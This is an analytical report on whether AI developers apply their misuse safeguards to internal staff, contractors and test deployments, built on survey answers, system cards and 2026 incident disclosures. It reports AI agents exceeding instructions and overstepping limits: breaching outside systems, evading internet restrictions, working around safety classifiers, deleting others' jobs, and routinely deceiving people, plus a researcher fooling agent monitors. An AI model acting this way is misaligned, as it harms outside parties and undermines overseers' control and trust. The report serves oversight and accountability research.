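| OpenAI | Refers to its answer on Critical models | Refers to its answer on Critical models | Refers to another answer, probably the one on monitoring coding agents |
| xAI | 30-day logs | Misuse protections; helpful-only limits | Did not respond |
| Z.ai | Misuse protections; helpful-only limits; 30-day logs; analysis of all use; live monitoring | Helpful-only limits; 30-day logs | Misuse protections; 30-day logs; analysis of all use; live monitoring |

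Z.ai again ticked three safeguards that it had left unticked in the previous edition, but it no longer ticked limits on helpful-only models. Taken literally, its answers mean that the company filters ordinary staff requests but does not require staff to apply for temporary access to helpful-only models. Z.ai may instead have overlooked the item or decided that it did not apply.

OpenAI's answer changed the most. It wrote that internal deployment becomes a concern when models reach High cyber capability because a model with strong hacking skills might copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research, "not because of misuse". This answer explains OpenAI's priorities more plainly than its Preparedness Framework does.

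OpenAI then described its monitor for internal coding agents, which reads an agent's full conversation history, including its written reasoning. The monitor alerts the company to actions that may conflict with the user's intent or break OpenAI's security or compliance policies. Only the policy check could catch an employee who wants the agent to do harm. OpenAI said it runs the monitor on all standard deployments of these agents, but did not mention ordinary chats.

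For the safeguards themselves, OpenAI again only referred readers to its answer to question 24. The institute had added a question since 2025, so question 24 now appears to be about when outside testing finished. OpenAI probably meant its answer about monitoring and reused the old reference.

The survey shows no change in Anthropic's position. The Future of Life Institute also reviewed Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy for evidence of internal controls and found "internal Usage Policy enforcement against employees up to and including the CEO" only among the policy's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends this enforcement to developers, but does not commit itself to it in that part of the policy.

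Meta answered only the question on timing, saying that outside experts had finished their tests before broad internal deployment. The institute also quoted Meta's promise to regularly assess the potential for catastrophic risk from internal use and, where appropriate, send summaries to the authorities. Neither the answer nor the promise shows whether Meta filters employees' requests.

### The recommendation to OpenAI

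OpenAI reported in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions that outside experts had finished their tests only after broad internal deployment. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI "Evaluate internal-deployment risks before broad internal use rather than after."

This advice is sensible because a test that finishes after hundreds of employees have started using a model can't influence the decision to give them access. But the advice is about testing, not misuse filters for staff.

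The institute also concluded that outside testing at OpenAI left the period of internal deployment "largely unassessed". That conclusion goes further than OpenAI's answer, which was only about when outside tests were complete. OpenAI also tests its models itself, and some outside tests may have begun before broad internal use.

Companies that gave less information received less specific criticism. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have answered the timing question in 2026, and the institute did not make a similar recommendation to either. It described OpenAI as the only company that had disclosed the order of testing and internal deployment, although its grading sheet also records Meta's answer. Someone who read only the recommendations might conclude that OpenAI tests later than its competitors, but the timing is unknown for two of them.

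### What a tick proves

A tick is a specific claim that evidence could disprove. Records showing that most of Z.ai's staff were using a model without any misuse protections in May 2026 would disprove its answer. But the only public evidence for that answer is still Z.ai's word. The institute listed "internal-deployment threat mitigation" among Z.ai's progress in 2026, although it found no public plan for monitoring or controlling the company's internal use.

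A tick also gives readers little of the information they need about the protection. A company could tick the misuse item whether it used a well-tested classifier to block dangerous requests or a crude list of forbidden words. The survey has no question about who is exempt, or whether contractors and AI agents count as staff. Its wording covers what the company "requires", so a company might tick an item that some of its teams ignore.

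Z.ai's changing answers are another reason for caution. It ticked five safeguards in July 2025, two in the December edition and four in 2026. The company may have changed its practices twice, but different employees may also have completed the survey or interpreted the items differently. The company did not explain the changes, so readers cannot tell which happened.

An empty box is even harder to interpret than a tick. It could mean the company lacks the safeguard, didn't want to answer, or couldn't accept the exact wording. Some items cover "all" internal use, so a company that logs 95% of staff requests could not truthfully tick the logging item and would look the same as a company that logs none. No company chose "none of the above", which would have been a clear denial.

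Anthropic's sentence gives outsiders little to check, because it would be true whether classifiers ran on nearly every internal tool or on just one. It was also true while contractors were using platforms on which Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off. The sentence may well be more accurate than ticked boxes, though, since safeguards can differ between internal tools.

The institute could reduce this problem by asking companies to answer separately for chat tools, coding agents, internal APIs and direct access to research models. Companies could then describe how their tools differ, and readers could still compare the answers.

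### Safeguards without formal rules

xAI appears to have reported in both 2025 editions that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployments, while ticking safeguards that it required for them. Both answers can be true. An engineering team can switch on a filter by default without a written procedure for deciding whether a model is safe for staff.

xAI's ticks are still less reassuring without a formal process. An outsider cannot tell who may switch off the filter or whether anyone has to record a reason. An engineer who removed the filter for a week might not break any written rule. The filter could also disappear when the company moved to a new model or rebuilt its internal tools.

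In the December 2025 edition, by contrast, Z.ai appears to have reported that it required the same risk management effort for internal and external deployments, but it did not tick misuse protections for internal use. In 2026 it said its safety team's work included classifiers and preventing jailbreaks, so its public products presumably have some protection against misuse. If the effort really was the same, it is hard to explain why Z.ai did not tick those protections for internal use too. It may have understood "effort" to mean testing before deployment, since the question asks about the level of testing.

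In 2026, as in July 2025, Z.ai reported formal rules that were less strict for internal than for external deployment. In 2026 it also ticked four safeguards. These answers are compatible because the company could run the same classifier on staff and customers but accept weaker test results before giving a model to staff, or allow staff more exemptions.

The answer about less strict rules covers situational awareness, scheming, AI research and hacking. Neither it nor any other option on formal rules mentions biology. So Z.ai's two answers together indicate that some protection applies when an employee asks a broadly deployed model about pathogens, but not what standard that protection has to meet.

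## Model variants and staff groups left outside the safeguards

Anthropic offers the same model under two names with different safeguards, and its employees appear to use the less restricted version for at least some of their work. It has explained how outside customers qualify for fewer restrictions, but the exemption rules it published in 2025 do not mention staff. OpenAI also limits who can use the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra and has not made clear which abilities its own employees can use. A promise about "Claude" or "Astra" could therefore be true of the version customers use without applying to the one the developer's own engineers use.

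### What each variant lacks

A helpful-only model lacks even refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the helpful-only version of the model as one that "does not include any safeguards".

Anthropic's 2025 challenge on chemical weapons gives a rough idea of how much more a helpful-only model reveals than a successful jailbreak does. Anthropic's scores across the eight questions average about 7.0 for helpful-only answers and 4.8 for successful jailbreaks. The average is crude because each question had its own checklist, and the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on one question. But an employee with a helpful-only model gets the fuller answers immediately, while the four people who completed the challenge each needed at least 33 hours.

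Checkpoints still in training may have learned only some of their refusals, or learned the wrong behaviour. Anthropic's August Risk Report, quoted by thezvi, describes a bug that taught an early version of the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to carry out bad behaviour it was only supposed to report. The checkpoint became less harmless and was about twice as likely as Claude Mythos Preview at a similar stage to continue a harmful answer someone else had begun. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from an earlier point, so customers never received that version, but staff who worked with the checkpoint had a model with weaker refusals.

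Researchers sometimes make a model's behaviour worse on purpose. To study how cheating in training affects behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulated tests, the model would give advice on making biological weapons if doing so would satisfy a grader. A statement that safeguards cover only "production models" would exclude this model.

A model that staff use before release may have all its refusal training but lack the tests and product features that accompany a launch. Anthropic's internal Model 2 had not been through the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web. Anthropic did review the model before giving it to staff, and gave it first to parts of the company with better controls. But thezvi notes that such reviews are much shorter than those before a public release and rely mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints.

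Some protections come from the product rather than the model. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its public Claude.ai service, safety instructions that the service adds to each conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An internal tool that used the final version of the model without those instructions would not get that improvement.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

A released model can also have a less restricted version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes two configurations with the same weights, which Anthropic called "the same underlying model" in its launch post. Fable 5 was for general use and Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners. The first of these partners were in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software.

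Fable 5 had new classifiers for four subjects:

- cybersecurity
- biology and chemistry
- distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers
- work that would speed up the development of frontier AI

When one of these classifiers detected its subject in a request made through Anthropic's apps, the request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the app told the user. Fable 5 also had the biological and chemical weapons classifiers that Anthropic says it has deployed with all its recent frontier models, so a partner using Mythos 5 for cyber defence may still have faced those older classifiers.

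Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.1 models. Vetted individuals and organisations could get Mythos 5.1 with relaxed biology safeguards through a life sciences programme, and Anthropic planned to relax cyber safeguards through another. Claude Enterprise subscribers could benefit from Mythos 5.1 without direct access to it, through Claude Security, a product that uses the model to scan their code and suggest repairs.

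Anthropic describes the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 inconsistently. It calls them "more permissive" in the system card's summary, but says the model has "no safeguards" in the explanation of its testing. The second description cannot apply to refusal training, because Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so it is not a helpful-only model.

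Mythos 5.1's refusals may still be weak protection against misuse by an employee. Anthropic found the model somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. Employees can make such claims more plausibly than most people, and their claims will often be true.

### Which version staff use

Anthropic's June system card lists four examples of how staff used Mythos 5. In one, they investigated a way of steering a model's behaviour, and in another they translated prompts for safety tests. In a third, a product engineer did routine software work, adding an optional setting for two Claude Code tools. Internal use therefore extended beyond the people who test dangerous abilities.

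The classifier for frontier AI development is further evidence that staff do not work under all of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic designed it to detect work such as building the systems that train large models, which is much of what its own researchers do. If the classifier applied to them as it does to customers, they would be switched to an older model whenever they did this work. Anthropic probably turns it off for these researchers, though it could still leave the biology classifiers on.

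Some classifiers do run on internal use. While monitoring staff use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model "working around safety classifiers" or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These and a few related problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored answers. The classifiers may have been those that Anthropic runs on its most autonomous internal agents, which are designed to control what the agents do.

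This evidence suggests that staff use Mythos for some work, with at least some controls on agents. It does not establish whether biological-weapons classifiers run on staff questions.

The answer is even less clear for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI limits access to the model's full cyber capabilities, so people with different permissions can get different help. Astra's high refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests is therefore weak evidence about users with fuller access, who are supposed to get some of the help that Astra refuses to others. The controls OpenAI placed on staff use in August do not show whether an ordinary engineer there is subject to the public restrictions or has access to the full capabilities.

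### The exemption for vetted users

When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote, "We allow some users to access models whose output isn't restricted by these classifiers." Anthropic manually checked these users' organisations, required a legitimate business reason, and limited the access to entities with which it had an established relationship.

Anthropic gave approved users "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions", so approval did not necessarily remove every filter. It continued to monitor these users and kept the right to switch the classifiers back on if it saw misuse or if a user went beyond the scope of the exemption. This implies that each exemption had a defined scope, though Anthropic did not publish any examples.

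Anthropic considered that an attacker might exploit the exemptions by getting approved as a trusted customer or by stealing an approved customer's API key, a code that gives software access to the model. It set security requirements for exempt users and paid outside firms to watch for leaked keys, particularly those belonging to exempt organisations. It considered an attacker unlikely to obtain a weapon this way.

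Anthropic probably meant customers when it wrote "some users", though the phrase could include employees. Checking whether an organisation is legitimate makes little sense for Anthropic's own employees, and the company describes the person who might abuse an exemption as a "trusted customer". The changelog of its Responsible Scaling Policy did group internal use with trusted users, but that doesn't show that Anthropic approves its own staff the way it vets customers.

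### The people who may need an exemption

Safety testers have the clearest need for exemptions, but a tester may need only one kind. For example, someone measuring a model's hacking skill can leave the biology classifiers on.

A researcher studying refusals may have to compare models that refuse with models that do not, and one training a new model will handle checkpoints that have not finished learning to refuse. Many other researchers could work with a biological-weapons classifier running, because tasks such as making a training system more efficient do not require advice on growing a virus.

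Engineers who write ordinary product code have the weakest case for an exemption from biology filters, but they may need one from cyber filters because software security work can look like an attack. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers would still block some harmless work.

Monitoring could make up for some missing filters, but it doesn't cover everyone either. According to Anthropic's August report, as quoted by thezvi, its main after-the-fact monitoring covers "most internal users" and excludes some forms of non-coding use, though Anthropic logs most of that traffic. The monitors are designed to detect agents that deceive users, sabotage their tasks or weaken security. They could therefore miss an employee who asked for weapons advice in a chat, either because the monitoring didn't cover that employee or type of use, or because the monitors weren't designed to detect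 such requests.

Contractors' need for unfiltered access also varies. The Next Web reported that most contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Those whose job was to compare two prepared answers would not have needed unfiltered access.

Developers give outside evaluators less restricted models so they can test what the models can do. Anthropic gives them a version with refusal training, one without it, or both. Some early customers and the evaluators who test hacking ability get models with reduced cyber safeguards. Government testers may also need this kind of access.

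### The argument over research exemptions

The strongest argument for exempting testers is that a filter can hide the ability they are trying to measure. In Anthropic's cyber tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers sent cyber requests to that older model. Mythos 5, which had the same weights as Fable 5, scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits. Someone who could test only Fable 5 might have concluded that the new model was no better at hacking than Opus 4.8.

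Refusals cause a similar problem. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to test whether the model could run an influence campaign. The model scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated, but it would have learned even less about the underlying ability from a model that refused the task.

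Testers also need unfiltered answers to judge the filters. For its 2025 tests, Anthropic built its scoring checklists from details that helpful-only models repeatedly gave. It also discarded ways of disguising questions that made them too complicated for a helpful-only model to answer. Without such a model, Anthropic could not have told whether a jailbreak failed because of the classifier or would have produced nothing useful anyway.

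Filters can also block harmless research. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist new jailbreaks, the share of harmless material it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on test sets including one of difficult biology questions. Anthropic expected to be able to reduce this rate, but a biologist who had about a fifth of their questions blocked would have good reason to ask for an exemption.

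These arguments justify removing a particular filter for a particular piece of work, but not giving a whole team unrestricted access indefinitely. The exemption can be narrow, as Anthropic's targeted exemptions for customers were meant to be, and can expire when the test ends. The company can also count the people who have it.

A useful disclosure of staff exemptions would include how long they last as well as how many people have them. In a hypothetical case, a developer lets 25 named testers work without a biology classifier. They would have 150 person-weeks of unfiltered access if the exemption lasted six weeks and 1,300 if it lasted a year, but the headcount would be the same. A company that controls access through named accounts should be able to calculate its own total.

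Time limits on exemptions have drawbacks. A team that tests every new checkpoint may need its exemption almost continuously, and managers who have to renew it every few weeks may start approving renewals without thinking. An exemption that expires during a long experiment could also waste expensive computing time. For a small team of full-time testers, a standing exemption with good logs and an annual review may be more sensible. The argument for a standing exemption is much weaker for an engineer who needs unfiltered access twice a year.

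Exempt roles also need careful vetting because they are attractive to attackers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone seeking weapons advice could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A person in such a role has an excuse for asking dangerous questions, so a reviewer may struggle to tell misuse from legitimate testing unless the tester recorded each test's purpose in advance.

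Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run the tests, by default, in an isolated environment with no internet access. The instructions should state what the model may do, and a monitor should end any run that goes beyond this. Anthropic adopted these practices after its models, running without cyber safeguards, reached real computer systems during evaluations. It says it follows them internally too, which makes them the most specific published conditions for its own staff's use of less restricted models. However, they apply only to cyber evaluations, and their main purpose is to contain the model.

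### Numbers, approval rules and time limits

The table shows how much Anthropic has disclosed about the groups that use its models with reduced safeguards. "Not given" means Anthropic's description of the arrangement omits the detail. "Not established" means the evidence above does not settle the point.

| Group | Reduced safeguards | Number of people | Approval rule | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
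| Customers exempted under the 2025 rules | Some real-time classifier actions switched off | Not given | Business need and manual vetting | Not given; Anthropic can restore the classifiers |
| Outside cyber evaluators | Reduced cyber safeguards | Not given | Anthropic asks them to commit to its safety practices | Not given |
| People on the feedback platforms | No biological-weapons classifiers | About 50,000 | None; an internal-use setting switched them off | Eleven months |
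| Anthropic employees | Mythos 5 for some work; exact safeguards not established | Not established | Not established, apart from the conditions for cyber evaluations | Not established |

Only one row gives both a headcount and a duration, and it describes a mistake. Anthropic worked out those figures after discovering the gap. A company that approves exemptions in advance should be able to produce such figures more easily, because it can record each person and date at the time.

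Google DeepMind has less reason to publish how many staff are exempt, because its framework requires no misuse safeguards for internal use. Knowing how many staff actually work without classifiers would still be useful, but it is unclear whether Google has published that number.

OpenAI's framework permits testing with model versions that rarely refuse, but it is not established how many employees can use them, who approves those employees, or for how long. The same three points are not established for Meta. In some years, xAI and Z.ai have each told the Future of Life Institute that staff must apply for temporary access to helpful-only models, but the survey option they ticked does not specify how long that access lasts or how many people have been approved.

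## What the incidents of 2026 revealed about safeguards inside developers

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had deliberately left off the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, because it was testing how well the models could hack. Anthropic's models were also running without cyber safeguards when they reached real computer systems during tests. Both companies have thus confirmed that their models sometimes run under weaker safeguards than most customers get.

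The incidents provide much less evidence about ordinary staff use, because most involved agents that exceeded their instructions during training or testing rather than employees who wanted dangerous help.

| Incident | Date | Release classifiers | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model built for long tasks takes unwanted actions during staff use | Disclosed 20 July | Not mentioned | Paused access, then restored it for a limited group with new monitoring |
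| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July; disclosed 21 July | Cyber classifiers off on purpose | Shut down the main model involved, isolated research systems and extended monitoring |
| Claude models reach real systems during outside cyber tests | From April; disclosed 30 July and 4 August | Cyber safeguards off on purpose | Paused cyber tests, then added a blocking classifier and rules for testers |
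| Contractors use Claude models outside their assigned work | Discovered in April; disclosed 14 August | Biology classifiers not blocking on one model | Closed off the access |
| An OpenAI agent gets past internet restrictions during training | 20 September | Not established | Paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |

### Why the classifiers were off

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The classifiers block this kind of work. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the models also lacked the system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) and automatic reviews it uses in its products.

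Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The copies in the test ran "without classifiers and with reduced safeguards", so a statement that GPT-5.6 Sol has cyber classifiers, though true of the product, would have been false for those copies.

OpenAI also admitted that research workloads, such as training and evaluation, "often do not include the production safeguards", among which it listed safety classifiers. This is the clearest statement from any of the companies that internal conditions differ from public ones, and it covers more than hacking tests. But "often" does not indicate what share of workloads lack the safeguards, and OpenAI's examples do not include an employee typing a question into a chat tool.

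Anthropic's incidents mostly reveal conditions at the organisations that test its models. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems from an outside company's test environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic wrote that the models in all four cases were "intentionally running without cyber safeguards".

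Anthropic's trusted partners also use Mythos 5 without those safeguards, so an employee using an unfiltered model may have the same access to cyber capabilities as a vetted customer. The comparison with "public" safeguards therefore depends on which customers the company means.

### Safeguards that could have stayed on

After the breach, OpenAI tested what its product safeguards would have done had they been in place. It built a new evaluation to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The rate with the system prompt and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they run, on records of the breach. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

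These results are preliminary, and OpenAI designed the new evaluation after learning what had gone wrong. OpenAI also found that its cyber classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. This is less informative because the task was to write exploits, so the classifiers would presumably have flagged many of those answers even if the agents had never left the test environment.

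Measuring a dangerous ability may justify switching off a classifier. It is a weaker reason to leave out instructions about which systems are off limits, or a reviewer that stops attacks on them, because a tester can learn whether a model can break into a practice target without letting it attack anyone else.

Anthropic's August rules for cyber testers follow this approach. The company acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

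It also built a classifier for its internal tests that detects attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments, but neither classifier checks staff requests for misuse.

### What the monitors missed

Before July, OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning mainly when employees used coding agents. It paid less attention to research workloads, so an engineer's coding session could get closer supervision than an agent in a hacking test.

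Other systems gave some warning. In May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet the next day.

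Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the incident as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI's own account largely supports that reading. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance at the time. Monitoring can therefore work as designed and still fail to protect anyone if the alert doesn't reach someone who will stop the activity.

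OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes when a monitor raises a concern. If the responders to a severe alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* (2026) also lists a monitoring system that checks each piece of a model's output as it is generated.

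OpenAI says the new monitors detect misbehaviour by the model, such as deception and sabotage. Its list of what they detect does not include employees' requests for dangerous scientific advice.

Anthropic monitored a few high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to a letter to the company published by Rep. Casar's office, the earliest of the three incidents happened in April and Anthropic did not detect it for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

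That criticism is fair if the company was relying on small samples. According to thezvi, 141,006 test runs had unintended internet access, and only three incidents came from them. If each incident appeared in a single transcript and the company read a random 1% of the transcripts, it would have had about a 3% chance of seeing any of the three. Sampling is a reasonable way to find common problems, but misuse by an employee is likely to be rare too, so a small sample would probably miss it.

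In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution.

### Two cases of staff use

The case that OpenAI described on 20 July is closer to ordinary staff use, because employees were giving a long-running model real work. In one internal evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but it also published them on a public code-sharing site. OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like this.

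Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. By 20 July, OpenAI had been running the model under these safeguards for several weeks without observing a serious attempt to get around them.

OpenAI does not mention release classifiers in its account, but this does not show whether they were running. They may have been running throughout, since a biology or cyber classifier would not be expected to flag results posted on the wrong website.

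On the day the post was published, however, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had been involved in the Hugging Face breach. That month, the company was closely monitoring one internal model's whole sessions while agents in its cyber tests ran without comparable monitoring. A single statement about "internal use" at OpenAI would have been misleading about either the model or the agents, if not both.

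Anthropic's August Risk Report, as thezvi describes it, includes a case with less supervision. An employee whose use the company did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent could start other agents, which also ran unmonitored and without the usual permission checks. The agents deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident, and Anthropic noticed and shut the agents down.

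The employee does not seem to have intended harm. But the case shows that at least one person at Anthropic could run agents in a sensitive setting without the monitoring that covered most colleagues. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring still did not cover all use on such computers.

### What the pauses covered

Pausing a model can protect against employee misuse more completely than a classifier, because nobody can misuse a model that is switched off, but the pause has to cover every copy. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the breach and locked their weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had since identified. That checkpoint had little traffic, but a company has to know that a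 checkpoint exists before it can apply any safeguard to it.

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. It stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its internal tests, until the new measures were in place. It also suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still off on 31 August. It did not announce a general suspension of employees' access to its models.

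OpenAI's pause on work with Astra in August affected more of its research. The company did not propose turning on its product classifiers throughout its research systems before that work resumed.

In late September, OpenAI again stopped work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and "inference with tool-use" for those models. That wording suggests the pause probably affected employees who used the models as agents, but may not have affected anyone chatting with them without tools.

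The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Neither explanation involves an employee seeking dangerous help. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but the press reports do not establish whether these included misuse classifiers.

### The closest cases to misuse by insiders

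The nearest documented case of misuse by insiders involved contractors, not employees. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few people at its data-labelling vendors had obtained an API key through a flaw and were using Claude models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reported that the access had lasted several weeks. For about two weeks, it included Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biology classifiers to block dangerous answers.

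Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It reviewed the logs and considered the risk low, according to thezvi, who also thought it unlikely that anyone had used the access for biological weapons. The contractors broke the access rules, but there is no public evidence that they wanted dangerous information. Still, the incident shows that people with inside access sometimes use models in ways the company has forbidden, and Anthropic did not find out until an outsider told it.

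The eleven-month gap in the biology filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms also exposed a mistake in its public reporting, because its February Risk Report had overlooked these platforms as a source of risk. In August, the company changed its February rating from "very low" to "low" and warned of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The 757 high-risk transcripts from Anthropic's own teams are the best available evidence about employees, but Anthropic appears to have examined them least. Staff read the 62 transcripts with no link to those teams or to red-teaming, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. The Next Web did not report that anyone had read the 757, so the finding of no clearly concerning misuse may not cover them.

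These disclosures cover events up to September 2026, and none describes an employee deliberately using a model to get help with a weapon or an attack. This is only weak evidence that no employee has done so, because the companies were mostly looking for misbehaving agents, and Anthropic's search for dangerous biology questions covered its feedback platforms rather than every tool its employees use.

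## Who outside the companies can check

No outsider appears to have publicly confirmed that any developer's misuse classifiers run on its employees' queries. Since 2025, independent researchers and government testers have seen unreleased models, prototype classifiers and internal monitoring systems. They have mostly used this access to study how models misbehave and how well public products resist misuse. Some of them could probably find out fairly quickly whether the classifiers run on employees' queries, if they chose to look and the company allowed it.

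### What each kind of evidence can show

In an outside check, someone the developer does not employ examines the developer's statement using evidence beyond the company's publications. The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how close the checker gets to the systems that staff use. Published documents do not qualify as an outside check, and survey answers barely qualify because the company writes them.

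| Evidence the checker sees | Example | Can it confirm that classifiers run on employees' queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Safety frameworks and system cards | No |
| Survey answers | The Future of Life Institute's survey | No |
| Interviews and internal papers | METR's assessment of four developers | Not by themselves, though they can show what the company intended |
| Testing of models | Government tests of classifiers | Only if the tester uses the same tools and permissions as staff |
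| Inspection of live systems and access records | A METR researcher's test of Anthropic's agent monitors | Yes, if the checker looks for misuse classifiers |

An honest, well-informed employee can still be wrong about which filters are running. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report overlooked the contractor platforms whose biological-weapons filters were off at the time, so an employee interviewed about them that month might well have said the filters were on.

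An interview may show more reliably than a test whether a company applies its release safeguards to its own staff. Testing a model usually provides better evidence because the tester observes the result directly. But a tester with a special account learns only how the safeguards on that account behave, and the company may have set up its employees' accounts differently.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

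Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also provided unpublished information about what the models could do, how their staff used AI, how they monitored that use, and how fast research was progressing.

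METR used this material to assess the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate inside a company without any person's knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might attempt harm and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against the company's security and monitoring. According to METR, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

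METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their unpublished information METR could disclose. They had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR pointed out a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved any disclosures. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

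Readers therefore can't infer much from what the report omits. If METR had noticed that one company ran no misuse classifiers on staff queries, the company could have withheld that fact, and METR might reasonably have decided that the redaction did not matter to a report about rogue agents.

METR does not appear to have examined misuse by staff. Its stated subject is "misalignment risks from AI agents". An agent that helps an employee make a weapon has that employee's permission, so it is not a rogue deployment. The information METR received about monitoring may have shown whether any company filtered its employees' requests, but neither the executive summary nor METR's later progress report mentions such filtering.

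One part of the work does bear indirectly on employees. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. He worked from inside Anthropic and played a misbehaving model. METR reports that he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. It also found that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes and brainstorming, so it concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard.

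That conclusion is more reassuring about models, whose written reasoning a company can monitor, than about employees, who can plan on paper. Rein's work is some evidence that a skilled insider could have evaded Anthropic's agent monitoring in early 2026, though he is a specialist and Anthropic may since have fixed what he found.

### Government tests of classifiers and helpful-only models

Government institutes have had unusually deep access to the classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. The testers could also read the chains of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI turned off some protections so the testers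 could probe others separately, and disabled the system that would normally ban their accounts.

The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the company strengthened its safeguards in response. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a jailbreak that worked across the whole subject, and they set off many warnings while developing it. An attacker without the testers' privileges would probably have lost the account before finding the jailbreak.

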